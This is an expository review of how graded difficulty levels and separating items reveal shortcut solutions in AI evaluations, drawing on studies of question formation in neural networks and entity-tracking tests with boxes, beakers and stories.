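# Graded difficulty levels as a way to detect shortcut solutions in AI evaluations

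## Shortcuts, intended skills and graded test sets

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to evaluate an AI system, usually by calculating the share of items it answers correctly. People then treat this score as a measure of some ability, such as reading comprehension, arithmetic or refusing dangerous requests. The score is not a reliable measure of that ability when a much simpler rule also gives correct answers on most of the items. If the makers of a multiple-choice test happened to put most of the right answers under option C, a model that always picks C will score well, and researchers won't be able to tell from the score alone that it used this rule.

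One proposed check is to group the items by how much structure they contain, such as the number of steps or clauses, and report accuracy for each group. A model that does well only in the easiest group, where the simple rule works, is then suspected of using that rule. The suspicion may be wrong, because models that have the ability also tend to make more mistakes on harder items.

### Shortcuts and intended skills

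*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups various known failures under the name "shortcut learning". In its simplest example, a neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers put the shapes in other places, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing because it had learned the locations, not the shapes. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on more pictures with the same layout would not show which of the three a network uses.

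Geirhos and colleagues arrange the rules a network could implement in nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, some of those also pass an ordinary test on new data drawn in the same way, and a smaller set still works when the data change systematically. The rule the researchers intended is in this last set. A shortcut passes the ordinary test but fails on the changed data. The right rule depends on human purpose, since people sort stars from moons by shape even though nothing in the pictures requires it.

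Nobody can say exactly which test items resemble the training data of a language model trained on a large part of the web, so it is more practical to define the terms by the test. The *intended skill* is the ability that the makers of a test want its score to measure. A *shortcut* is a simpler rule that gives the right answer on many test items without the intended skill. A *positional shortcut* bases the answer on where something appears, regardless of its content. The star-and-moon network used one, and so does a model that always picks option C.

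Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to check whether a shortcut could explain a result by running baselines that cannot have the intended skill, such as a program that answers questions about a film without access to the film. They also want tests on systematically changed data to become routine. They think a good test of this kind has a clear shift from the training data, a well-defined solution and a difficulty at which most current models struggle. The difficulty requirement is about where to spend effort, and it helps little with diagnosis because models can struggle on a test for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

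### Turning a statement into a question

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb (*is*, *can*, *does*) to the front. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?" A learner who has seen only sentences like this could have learned to move either the first auxiliary in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy." The main-clause rule gives "Is the man who is tall happy?" The first-auxiliary rule gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which is ungrammatical.

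Linguists have long argued over this pair of rules, because children settle on the main-clause rule even though they seldom hear a sentence that would show which rule is correct. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports that such sentences made up 0.22% of a corpus meant to resemble what children hear.

If the main-clause rule is the intended skill, the first-auxiliary rule is a positional shortcut. A *separating item* is a test item on which the shortcut and the intended skill give different answers. "The man who is tall is happy" is a separating item, but "The man is happy" is not. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) writes the condition as s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 0, meaning that the syntactic (main-clause) rule is right on item x and the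 positional (first-auxiliary) rule is wrong.

A *level* is a group of test items with the same amount of structure, here the same number of clauses. Higher levels can include non-separating items. "The man is greeting a child who is crying" has two clauses, just like the sentence about the tall man, but its first auxiliary is also its main one, so both rules produce the correct question. The first-auxiliary rule would therefore score 50% on a two-clause level with equal numbers of the two sentence types, and 0% on a level made up only of sentences like the one about the tall man. It scores 100% on the one-clause level.

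A shortcut's *heuristic baseline* is the score it would get by itself at each level. For example, in tests where a model must track the contents of boxes, repeating the starting state gives the right answer for every box that nobody has touched. A model's *level profile* is its accuracy at each level, which means little unless it is compared with the baseline.

Whether a sentence can distinguish the two rules also depends on how answers are scored. Both rules turn the sentence about the tall man into a question that begins with "Is", so a grader who checks only the first word sees no difference. The same grader would see a difference with "The man who can swim is happy", because one rule produces a question that begins with "Is" and the other produces one that begins with "Can".

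### What networks did with the two rules

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, ran the experiment on recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. They built a small artificial fragment of English and trained the networks either to copy a statement or to turn it into a question. They left out of the training data any questions formed from statements with a relative clause on the subject, like the one about the tall man. The networks still had to copy such statements, so the sentence type was familiar. Five of the six network types got over 94% of outputs exactly right on new sentences of the kinds they had practised. On the withheld questions, the best type got about 13% exactly right.

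Many of those errors were dropped or swapped words, so the researchers examined the first word of the output, using only sentences with two different auxiliaries. Three of the six network types mostly moved the first auxiliary, and one type tended to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The other two had no strong tendency either way and often produced an auxiliary that was not in the sentence. Random starting values made a large difference. Most networks of one type scored low, but one was almost perfect.

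The larger follow-up, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), reports medians over 100 runs of each type of network. LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, scored 94 to 100% on the ordinary test but put the correct auxiliary first in 1 to 5% of the withheld questions. One variant of the GRU, a related design, reached 78% on the withheld questions. A network whose computation followed the correct grammatical tree of each sentence reached 99%.

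When the researchers added examples to the training data that distinguish the main-clause rule from the shortcut, a plain sequential network reached 100%, so it was capable of learning the rule. They also tried a second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present, where the verb must agree with its subject and the shortcut is to agree with the nearest noun. The GRU variant that had scored 78% on questions scored 0% on this task, while the tree-based network still scored 94%. Success on such examples therefore rules out one named shortcut on one task, but does not establish a general grasp of sentence structure.

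Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, at first looked worse. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, found that they scored at least 95% on the ordinary test but had a median accuracy of 0.03% on the first word of separating questions. Then Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained similar models far past the point where the ordinary score levelled off, which was when earlier teams had stopped. Average accuracy on the separating questions rose from under 40% to a little under 90%. The ordinary score doesn't show which rule a model is learning. Very shallow and very deep models both did badly.

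Later work points to the training data and the training objective. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied the statements that their models had to copy. When no statement had a clause interrupting the main one, none of 50 runs learned the main-clause rule, although all of them scored 100% on the ordinary test. With mixed data, the runs that stabilized scored either 100% or 0% on separating items, and the others fluctuated during training. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) attributes the preference for the main-clause rule to pre-training on large amounts of text, not to the architecture.

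Evidence from one language carries over to another only weakly. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested subject-verb agreement in English after removing the deciding sentences from the English training text. Deciding sentences in earlier German training raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 5.5 points when they were in earlier English training.

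The scoring method still affects which rule a model appears to favour. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) found that a plain transformer favoured the main-clause rule when they scored only the first word of each output, but the first-auxiliary rule when they scored the whole sentence. Their own design, which adds a memory suited to nested structure, produced the complete correct question 32% of the time, compared with typically 0% for earlier models.

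Greater size alone did not stop large language models from using the shortcut. Mueller and colleagues gave models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 up to eight worked examples in the prompt. Most did well on sentences that fit both rules, but their results varied widely on sentences where the rules give different answers. By 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90% in all nine categories of a test built from pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. Three of the categories covered question formation, but the test required only recognising the correct question, which is easier than producing it.

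The results for small models in the same study show why the baseline has to be the shortcut's score rather than chance. Transformers trained on ten million words preferred the correct question in 55.7% of pairs, significantly above the 50% expected by chance. But a model that only counts sequences of up to five words, and so has no representation of clauses, scored 60.7% after training on the same text.

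### A formula for the level profile

Suppose that a model uses the intended skill on a share q of the items and the shortcut on the rest. Let s_k be the success rate of the skill at level k, and g_k the success rate of the shortcut there, which is the heuristic baseline. The model's accuracy at level k is then

a_k = q·s_k + (1 − q)·g_k

and the headline score is the average of the a_k, each weighted by its level's share of the items.

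A value of q between 0 and 1 can describe a real network. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) studied a half-trained transformer that got 30% of the separating questions right. They switched off selected attention heads, the components that pass information between words. With one set of heads off, the network scored 100% on those questions. With another set off, it scored 0% on them and 100% on the ordinary test, as the first-auxiliary rule would. Both rules were present in the same network, and in most of the configurations the researchers tried, both remained until the end of training.

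For example, a test could have three levels, with 70% of the items needing one step, 20% needing two and 10% needing three. One model uses only the shortcut (q = 0), and another uses only the skill (q = 1) and succeeds at each step with probability 0.78.

| Level | Share of items | Shortcut model | Skilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 78% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 61% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 47% |
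| Headline score | | 71.5% | 71.5% |

The headline scores agree because easy items dominate the test, and the shortcut model does better on those. With equal numbers of items at each level, the shortcut model would score about 42% and the skilled model about 62%. A level profile shows this difference without changing the test. It also shows that both models get worse as the levels rise, which makes the diagnosis difficult.

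### Why a fall in accuracy is not enough

The skilled model's decline is *compounding error*, the fall in accuracy caused by small, independent mistakes at each step. If each step succeeds with probability p and one wrong step makes the answer wrong, then n steps succeed with probability p^n. For p = 0.78, the probabilities for one, two and three steps are 0.78, 0.61 and 0.47, and accuracy falls only because there are more steps. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives a similar example in which four software repairs, each with an 80% chance of success, all succeed about 41% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) restates a 2023 argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that uses the same formula. In that argument, a text of n tokens with an error rate of e per token (a word or piece of a word) is correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

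Real models depart from the p^n formula, so one can't test a profile against it as if it were a law. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, finds departures in both directions. If the formula did hold, a skilled model that started at 95% would score about 90% and 86% at the next two levels, while the shortcut model in the table starts at 95% and falls to 20% and 10%.

Accuracy can fall more slowly than p^n if a model sometimes recovers from a mistake. *Faith and Fate* (2023) allows for this with the bound s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c)·s_(n−1) + c, where ε is the chance of an error at a step and c is the highest chance of returning to a correct result after an error. With ε = 0.22 and c = 0.1, the upper bound on accuracy is 78% after one step, 63% after two and 53% after three, and it levels off near 31% instead of falling towards zero.

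It can also fall faster. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that accuracy per turn dropped as tasks grew longer, even for models that had made no errors in the first hundred turns. *Benchmarking the Residual* cites an agent that fixed 58.9% of bugs when it started each one from a correct state of the code, but 36.5% when it had to build on its own earlier changes. Longer tasks may also contain steps that are harder in themselves. A model can therefore use the intended skill throughout and still show a steep drop as tasks get longer.

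A profile alone cannot show whether a model uses the shortcut or the intended skill. Three levels supply three values of a_k, but the formula has seven unknowns: q, three values of s_k and three of g_k. Working out the heuristic baseline removes three of them, which leaves four. For example, the profile 95, 20, 10 fits a model that always uses the shortcut as well as it fits one that always uses the skill, if the skill succeeds 95, 20 and 10% of the time at the three levels.

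Separating items supply the missing information. An evaluator can divide the items of a level into those the shortcut gets right and those it gets wrong. The model scores q·s_k + 1 − q on the first group, where g_k is 1, and q·s_k on the second, where g_k is 0. The difference between the two scores is 1 − q, the share of items on which the model used the shortcut. If a model scores 90% on the first group and 30% on the second, q is 0.4, and the skill succeeds 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the time when the model uses it.

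At level 2 of the worked example, the shortcut scores 20%, so a model that relies on it gets one item in five right and the other four wrong. A model with a weak skill and no shortcut gets about 20% of the items right in each of these two groups. The two models therefore have about the same accuracy at this level but make errors on different items.

The subtraction depends on the model applying the shortcut without errors, and on the skill being equally likely to succeed on both kinds of item. The second assumption often fails. Yang and colleagues found that small transformers did worse on questions about "the man who the boy did see" than about "the man who did read the book", although the first-auxiliary rule fails on both. Sentences at the same level can differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, so some experimenters use matched pairs, in which both items have the same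 structure but only one contains the helpful cue.

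## Tracking the contents of boxes: models that repeated the starting state

Entity tracking means following how things change over the course of a text. For example, a reader who learns that a key is in a chest, and then that someone has taken it out, knows that the chest no longer holds the key. To test whether language models can do this, researchers describe a starting state, list some changes and ask about the result. The simplest shortcut is to ignore the changes and repeat the starting state. Researchers separated the items that this shortcut answers correctly from the rest, scored each group, and found that several models were using it.

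### Beakers that nobody had touched

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, asked whether language models represent the situation that a text describes. They tested two models, BART and T5, on a data set called Alchemy. Each Alchemy text gives the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations what each beaker held after the instructions. The probe was correct for 75.0% of the beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5.

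Li and colleagues also calculated that the obvious shortcut, predicting that every beaker still holds its starting contents, would score 62.7%. A probe on a network with random weights scored 64.9%. The trained models scored ten to thirteen points above these figures, which looked like modest evidence of tracking.

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) reanalyzed the same results according to how each beaker's contents changed. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so the correct answer was identical to the starting state in 62.7% of cases. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had held liquid ended up empty. An instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is often enough to predict this, whatever the beaker held before. Kim and Schuster called both kinds of case, 87.6% of the total, trivial. Only the other 12.4% required combining the starting state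 with the instructions. The probe scored 86.8% on the trivial cases and 3.1% on the rest.

Weighted by their shares, the two parts add up to roughly the headline score:

0.876 × 86.8% + 0.124 × 3.1% = 76.0% + 0.4% = 76.4%

The cases that tested tracking contributed less than half a point. The probe scored lower than a rule combining two shortcuts could. That rule repeats the starting state unless an instruction empties the beaker, and it could score up to 87.6%.

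As further evidence, the 2021 paper reported that the probe on T5 got all seven beakers right in 14.3% of the texts, which repeating the starting state never does. But the two shortcuts together could also get some of these texts right, because a text in which someone only drained beakers contains no hard cases. The researchers also copied the activations for a drained beaker from one text into another in which a different beaker had been drained. T5's next instruction was then compatible with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 29 to 38% without the copying. Kim and Schuster replied that the copied beaker had always been drained completely, so the experiment mainly shows that the word "drain" affects how the model represents a beaker.

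Their objection was weaker for a second data set, from a text-based game. The probe scored 96.9% on it, while a rule that always gives the most common answer from the training data scored 88.5%. Kim and Schuster therefore called the evidence for tracking inconclusive. They did not claim that the models lacked the ability, because the set-up could also be at fault.

### The boxes test

They then built their own test, in which the model has to answer in words. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one to another box. For example, Box 1 contains the book, Box 2 contains the apple, and someone moves the book into Box 2. The correct answer for Box 2 is "the apple and the book", but a model that repeats the starting state answers "the apple".

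A program generated 2,200 such scenarios from a list of 100 everyday objects, with at most three in a box at any time. Each scenario included a question about every box before the first operation and after each one, for a total of 7 × 13 = 91 questions. An answer counted as correct only if it named every object in the box and no others. Kim and Schuster left out any operation that simply empties a box, to block the shortcut from Alchemy.

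The models were compared with a deliberately strong random baseline, which names zero to three objects drawn only from the clauses that mention the queried box. A baseline that drew from all the objects in the text would have been much easier to beat.

Two graphs showed the results, one for boxes whose contents differed from the starting state and one for boxes whose contents matched it. In both, the difficulty level was the number of operations that had affected the queried box. Two versions of Flan-T5, a model that Google had tuned to follow instructions, scored high at every level when the contents matched the starting state and near zero when they differed. GPT-3 also mostly repeated the starting state, though it did so less reliably as the number of operations grew. Of the models in this first comparison, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the random baseline on boxes whose contents differed.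 Its accuracy there fell with roughly every further operation but was still more than 25% after seven.

Kim and Schuster checked whether GPT-3.5 was using another shortcut, copying the pattern of the two worked examples in the prompt. When they rewrote the examples with different objects and phrasing ("Take the furby out of Container A"), accuracy fell only slightly. In another variant, some operations moved "the contents of Box 2" without naming the objects, so the model had to know what was in the box at that moment. GPT-3.5 still beat the baseline when there were few operations, but its lead disappeared quickly as the number grew. GPT-4, which came out during the project, did considerably better on every variant but also declined with more operations.

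Training on the task removed this failure in T5, which was almost perfect on new scenarios after a single pass through training examples from the boxes test. When the training examples contained at most two operations, T5 was still right more than 45% of the time on longer sequences. It fell to the level of the random baseline when the training examples were both short and worded differently from the test. The architecture could therefore learn more than the shortcut, as could the networks that learned the main-clause rule once they saw deciding sentences.

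### Why the changed boxes matter more than the count

Grading difficulty only by the number of operations would have revealed much less. A model that repeats the starting state scores 100% before any operation and 0% after one, because a single operation always changes the box's contents. After two or more, it is right only if the box is back to its starting contents, for example after a watch is put in and taken out again. Its accuracy therefore starts near 100% and collapses as operations are added, but a model that tracks the contents badly can show the same pattern because its errors compound.

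Changed boxes are separating items, and boxes that have returned to their starting contents are not. After the same number of operations, a bad tracker should do about equally badly on both, while a model that repeats the starting state gets the returned boxes right and the changed boxes wrong. Flan-T5's two scores differed by close to 100 points, so by the formula in the previous section it almost always used the shortcut. The formula underestimates how often GPT-3 used the shortcut, because GPT-3 also made mistakes in applying it.

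An experiment by Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, shows what happens when only the count is available. In one of their tasks, three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, and swap what they hold up to ten times. The model must say what one of them holds at the end. The researchers scored a "stateless" baseline, which answers from the starting state, at every number of swaps. These are the accuracies for up to five swaps, without any instruction to reason step by step:

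| Swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the starting state | 100% | 35% | 40% | 37% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 62% | 45% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 38% | 38% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o plainly doesn't use the shortcut, and Llama 3 70B doesn't use it after one swap. From three swaps on, Llama scores about what the shortcut would get. Guessing among the three possible answers would get about the same score, so the profile doesn't distinguish the shortcut from guessing.

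In a related task about people standing in a line, Rezaee and colleagues also tried using only questions whose answer differed from the starting state. This made the test harder, especially for the models that did well after few swaps and badly after many. It also helped explain why accuracy had not fallen when the line had five people instead of three. With more people, a random question is more likely to concern two whose order the swaps have not affected, so a model that ignores the swaps and answers from the starting order is right more often.

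GPT-4o stayed near 100% through all ten swaps, with a low of 90%. Its answers grew longer as the number of updates grew, even when the prompt did not ask for reasoning, which Rezaee and colleagues take as a sign that it was writing out the intermediate steps. A model that has to answer at once cannot do that. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested Google's gemma-4-26b under that restriction, using objects that swap places. It asked separately about objects that the last swap had moved and objects that no swap had touched, for which repeating the starting state always gives the right answer. To check for other causes of failure, it also asked what the last swap had been and, with the correct current state already given in the prompt, where an object was. The model could still read the events, and its failures came from updating the state.

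The split by contents detects only one shortcut. Kim and Schuster also trained a T5 model from random weights, and it learned to answer "empty" for almost every box. Measuring its use of that rule would require comparing empty boxes with non-empty ones.

Comparing scores by number of operations has also revealed a different kind of fault. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes the boxes test as now part of the official evaluation for the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child hears. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) at first saw a 17-point gain on the test from giving some words a starting representation based on images. She then found that, throughout training, scores were lowest on questions with no operations and highest on questions with five. Tracking the boxes' contents would not explain that order. The evaluation compares the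 probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, and the options' length and frequency were influencing the result. A model with no training at all scored about 42%, far above the nominal chance level. Bylinina stopped interpreting the scores and now checks every such test on an untrained model first.

### Training on code

The 2023 results did not explain why GPT-3.5 could track boxes when GPT-3 could not. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models on large amounts of program code, and had also tuned some of them with human feedback. When Kim and Schuster compared six versions, all the models trained on code, including one that had received no human feedback, did better than the others. Tracking the values of variables is important for writing correct code, so code might teach this ability better than ordinary text does. But OpenAI had published little about how the models differed.

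*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) repeated the comparison with open models. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version of it further trained on code, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama. For the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, the code versions were consistently better on boxes affected by at least one operation. The gains were minor for the smallest Llama pair and for Google's Gemma.

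Scoring each level separately showed whether gains came from better tracking or better copying of the starting state, which an average over all questions would have mixed together. At 70 billion parameters, the base model already got nearly all the untouched boxes right, so the improvement had to come from boxes with at least one operation. At 7 billion parameters, most of Code Llama's small gain came from boxes with zero or one operation.

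A comparison from the same study shows that the average can even put two models in the wrong order. FLoat is the original Llama 7B with extra training on arithmetic, and an earlier paper reported that this training improved tracking.

| Questions | Llama 7B | FLoat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No operations on the box | 97.9% | 89.3% |
| One or more operations on the box | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| All questions together | 28.7% | 27.6% |

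Llama has the higher overall score because it is better at repeating the starting state. FLoat is slightly better on the boxes that need tracking, though neither model beats the random baseline there. The figures imply that about 26% of the questions concerned untouched boxes, and that nearly nine tenths of Llama's correct answers were to those questions.

Further training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit in the other pairs either. Instruction tuning helped base models more than code models. The best result overall was 64.9% on boxes with at least one operation, from an instruction-tuned Code Llama with 70 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues caution that the comparison between code and mathematics is uneven, because one of the mathematics data sets was about a hundredth the size of Code Llama's code data. They also split their results only by the number of operations, so the group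 with one or more operations includes some boxes that had returned to their starting contents.

### Stories instead of boxes

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) challenged the conclusion that tracking needs large models trained on code. In their view, the boxes test is closer to executing a program than to understanding a text, and nobody had measured how well people do on a comparable task. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote templates for short stories in which someone tidies a room. In one, Sophia puts a key into a basket and notices a photo there, then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. The question is where the key is.

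The stories have five levels. The first has one object in one place, and in the second that object moves to another place. The third has two objects and three places, the fourth has three of each, and the fifth has four of each. In the open version of the task, people and models had to name the place. In the other version, people chose between two answers, while the researchers checked which of two continuations a model gave a higher probability. In one continuation, the character later picks up the object from the right place, and in the other, from a wrong one.

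The researchers tested 48 native English speakers on the first four levels only. Participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer. After the researchers excluded people who scored under 50% on a task, 41 remained for the open questions and 43 for the two-way choice. Between the first level and the fourth, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% on the open questions and from 89.0% to 76.0% on the two-way choice.

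Harder stories are also longer, so people might have forgotten what they read earlier. To control for this, Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about, and therefore how recently the story had mentioned it. Position had no significant effect, while the effect of complexity remained. People can follow where a key has gone, yet their scores still fall by 22 points over four levels, so a downward slope alone is not evidence of a shortcut.

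The researchers tested Pythia, a family of openly documented models in many sizes. On the two-way choice, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Accuracy reached the human level at 410 million parameters, less than a thirtieth of the 13 billion at which the Code Llama models had shown robust tracking of boxes. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, stayed near 100% at every level. Replacing the objects with invented words or unlikely objects, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by at most three points, so the models were not relying on knowledge of where people usually keep things.

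### A missing skill or an artificial task?

The format of a test affects how well a model does on it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B on a reworded boxes test. With no examples in the prompt, the model got 28.8% of boxes right after one operation, 56.3% after two and 26.5% after three. With two examples, it got 91.3%, 73.7% and 72%. The rise and fall in the scores without examples has little to do with how hard the tracking is.

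Format does not so easily explain the failures of Flan-T5 and GPT-3. Their prompts contained two examples, and both models answered questions about untouched boxes well. Asked in the same format about boxes whose contents had changed, they could still produce the right kind of answer, but they gave the old contents. The finding that they used the shortcut on this test therefore stands, even if they might not have used it with a story.

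The stories count against the earlier reading if it is extended to say that such models have no ability to track entities. In the second-level example that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the wrong continuation has the character pick up the object from its starting place, and a model that repeated the starting state would prefer that continuation. Small models trained mostly on ordinary text can evidently do better than that when the update is simple and the test requires only a preference between continuations.

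But the claim that models below a billion parameters match people at tracking holds only for the two-way choice. On the open questions, which are closer to the boxes test, the Pythia models scored at or below chance. Question-answering versions of OLMo 2, another open family, scored 55.3% at 1 billion parameters, 65.6% at 13 billion and 93.5% at 32 billion, while the human average was 75.3%. The models' averages include the fifth level, which people did not attempt, but this does not change the conclusion. People also worked against the clock and from memory, whereas a model can refer back to any word of the story. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and reported that they themselves had no trouble with the boxes when they could reread it.

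The levels of the two tests also measure different things. In the boxes test, a higher level means more changes to the queried box. In the printed examples of the stories, a higher level means more objects besides the queried one, which never moves more than once after it is first placed, even at the fifth level. This may be why 70-billion-parameter models score near 100% on every level of the stories, while Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of them, fell to 57.3% after seven operations on a box, even with two examples.

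The stories allow another shortcut. In every printed example, the answer is the last place mentioned together with the queried object. A model could score 100% at all five levels by finding that place and ignoring everything else. Neither the recency control nor the invented words rule this out. The recency control varies how far back the last mention is, not whether it gives the answer. The stories contain no items on which this shortcut and the intended skill give different answers, so both would produce a flat profile near 100%.

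Arguably, tracking an object in such simple stories is just finding its last mention, and people do the same. One variant of the boxes test could settle whether a model can do more. In it, somebody moves "the contents of Box 2" without naming them, so an object may no longer be in the last box it was mentioned with. When Kim and Schuster trained T5 on this variant, it did only slightly worse than on the original test, but almost all its mistakes were on items that depended on such moves. The stories could include similar events, such as a character emptying the basket into the drawer. The two studies have no models in common, so running GPT-3-era models and Pythia on both tests, with such sentences added, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

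## Right answers at the hardest level from an unintended method

A model that gives the right contents for a box after seven operations is doing more than repeating the starting state. But it may not be following the box through each operation, which is the skill Kim and Schuster built the boxes test to measure. Tang and colleagues examined the internal activations of CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B and found that the models handle removed objects with a rule that is wrong in general but gives the right result for every removal in the original test.

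### No running record of the boxes

Each text in their version of the test ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to supply the next word. The model could do this by keeping a list of the contents of all seven boxes and updating it after every operation. If it does, the activations at the final "the" should contain the location of every object, whichever box the sentence names.

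Tang and colleagues trained three sets of probes on the activations at that word, with one probe in each set for each of the 100 possible objects. The global probes predicted which box held the object, if any. The local probes predicted only whether the object was in the queried box, and the mention probes predicted whether the text had named it at all. Most of the 100 objects are missing from any given text, so a probe could score well by always predicting "absent". To account for this, the researchers also scored the probes only on objects that the text mentioned. For CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%), while the local probes reached nearly 90% (chance is 50%). The mention probes also did well, so the activations contained information about other objects, but that information was not organized by box.

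A running record might also exist elsewhere in the model. The researchers probed the box number that ends each operation, because a model that updates as it reads should represent the box's new contents by that point. For CodeLlama, the probes identified only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually in it. At the final "the", the figures were 63% and 57%.

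The model could also wait for the question and then work through the operations one by one in successive layers. In that case, the box's earlier states should be readable in earlier layers than its final state. Tang and colleagues found no such order in either model on items that the models answered correctly. They conclude that the models gather the relevant mentions in parallel once the question names a box.

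Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found something similar in four Gemma and Llama models. Their texts put one object in each of three boxes and then swap the contents of two. The researchers copied activations between texts that differed in a few words to see which positions passed information to the answer. The models retrieved the object's name directly from its first mention, and the swap only changed which mention they retrieved it from. When asked about Box R after a swap with Box S, they retrieved what Box S had held at the start. Three of the four models ranked the right object first in 99 to 100% of cases, and the smallest did so in 71%. The main experiments used a single swap, and none added or removed objects.

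Neither result shows a shortcut, because a person could also answer every question correctly without keeping a running record, by waiting for the question and then rereading the text.

### The remove tag

To handle a removal, a model has to avoid naming something the text mentions. Tang and colleagues measured how strongly CodeLlama favoured an object as the next word, with and without an instruction to remove it. The instruction raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the removed object's score least, so it fell in the ranking. It also fell, though by less, when the question was about a box it had never been in, so the suppression was not limited to the box it had left.

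To locate the signal, the researchers trained 700 more probes, one for each pairing of an object with a box, to classify the pair as absent, present or removed. Both the object's name and the box number in the remove instruction carried this information. The researchers then erased it from the activations at one of these words. Erasing it at the object's name, in the early layers, made the removed object reappear in the model's answer, but erasing it at the box number did not. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

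They call this signal a "remove tag". The tag that affects the answer is attached to the object, not to its place in a particular box, so after "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model tends to leave the jar out of every box.

Global removal does no harm in the original test because it gives the same answer as local removal. Each object occurs only once, every removal takes an object from the box that holds it, and no removed object comes back, so an object that leaves its box has left all the boxes. This is true after one operation and after twelve. Longer items contain more removals, but the two methods still give the same answers. In the formula for the level profile, global removal therefore has the same success rate on these operations as correct removal at every level k, and scores by level cannot distinguish the two.

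Moves are more complicated, because a moved object has to disappear from one box and appear in another. Tang and colleagues found that a move adds a remove tag at the object's name and an "exist tag" at the number of the new box. The remove tag must therefore be a penalty that other signals can outweigh, since a complete ban would make the model fail every question about the new box.

Longer texts may even favour the faulty rule. The information at the box number, which a correct method would need, became harder to read as the number of preceding phrases grew, while the tag at the object's name stayed about as strong.

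### Three kinds of separating item

With the faulty rule identified, Tang and colleagues could write items on which it fails. They made 300 of each of three kinds:

- **Impossible removal.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Two objects with the same name.** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text says to remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
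- **Returned object.** The text says to remove the peach from Box 1 and then to put the peach in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

Under global removal, the model should leave out the hat, the pill and the peach. The researchers counted how often it did so, then erased the remove tag in the failed cases to see whether the object came back. The repair rates are for whichever single layer worked best.

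| Kind of item | Model | Object wrongly left out | Failures repaired by erasing the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible removal | CodeLlama-13B | 84% | 66% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 59% |
| Two objects with the same name | CodeLlama-13B | 56% | 73% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 27% | 74% |
| Returned object | CodeLlama-13B | 62% | 24% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 50% |

Each of these items has one removal, and in the third kind a single put follows it. They are among the easiest in the test by number of operations, yet they expose a fault that items with twelve operations could not.

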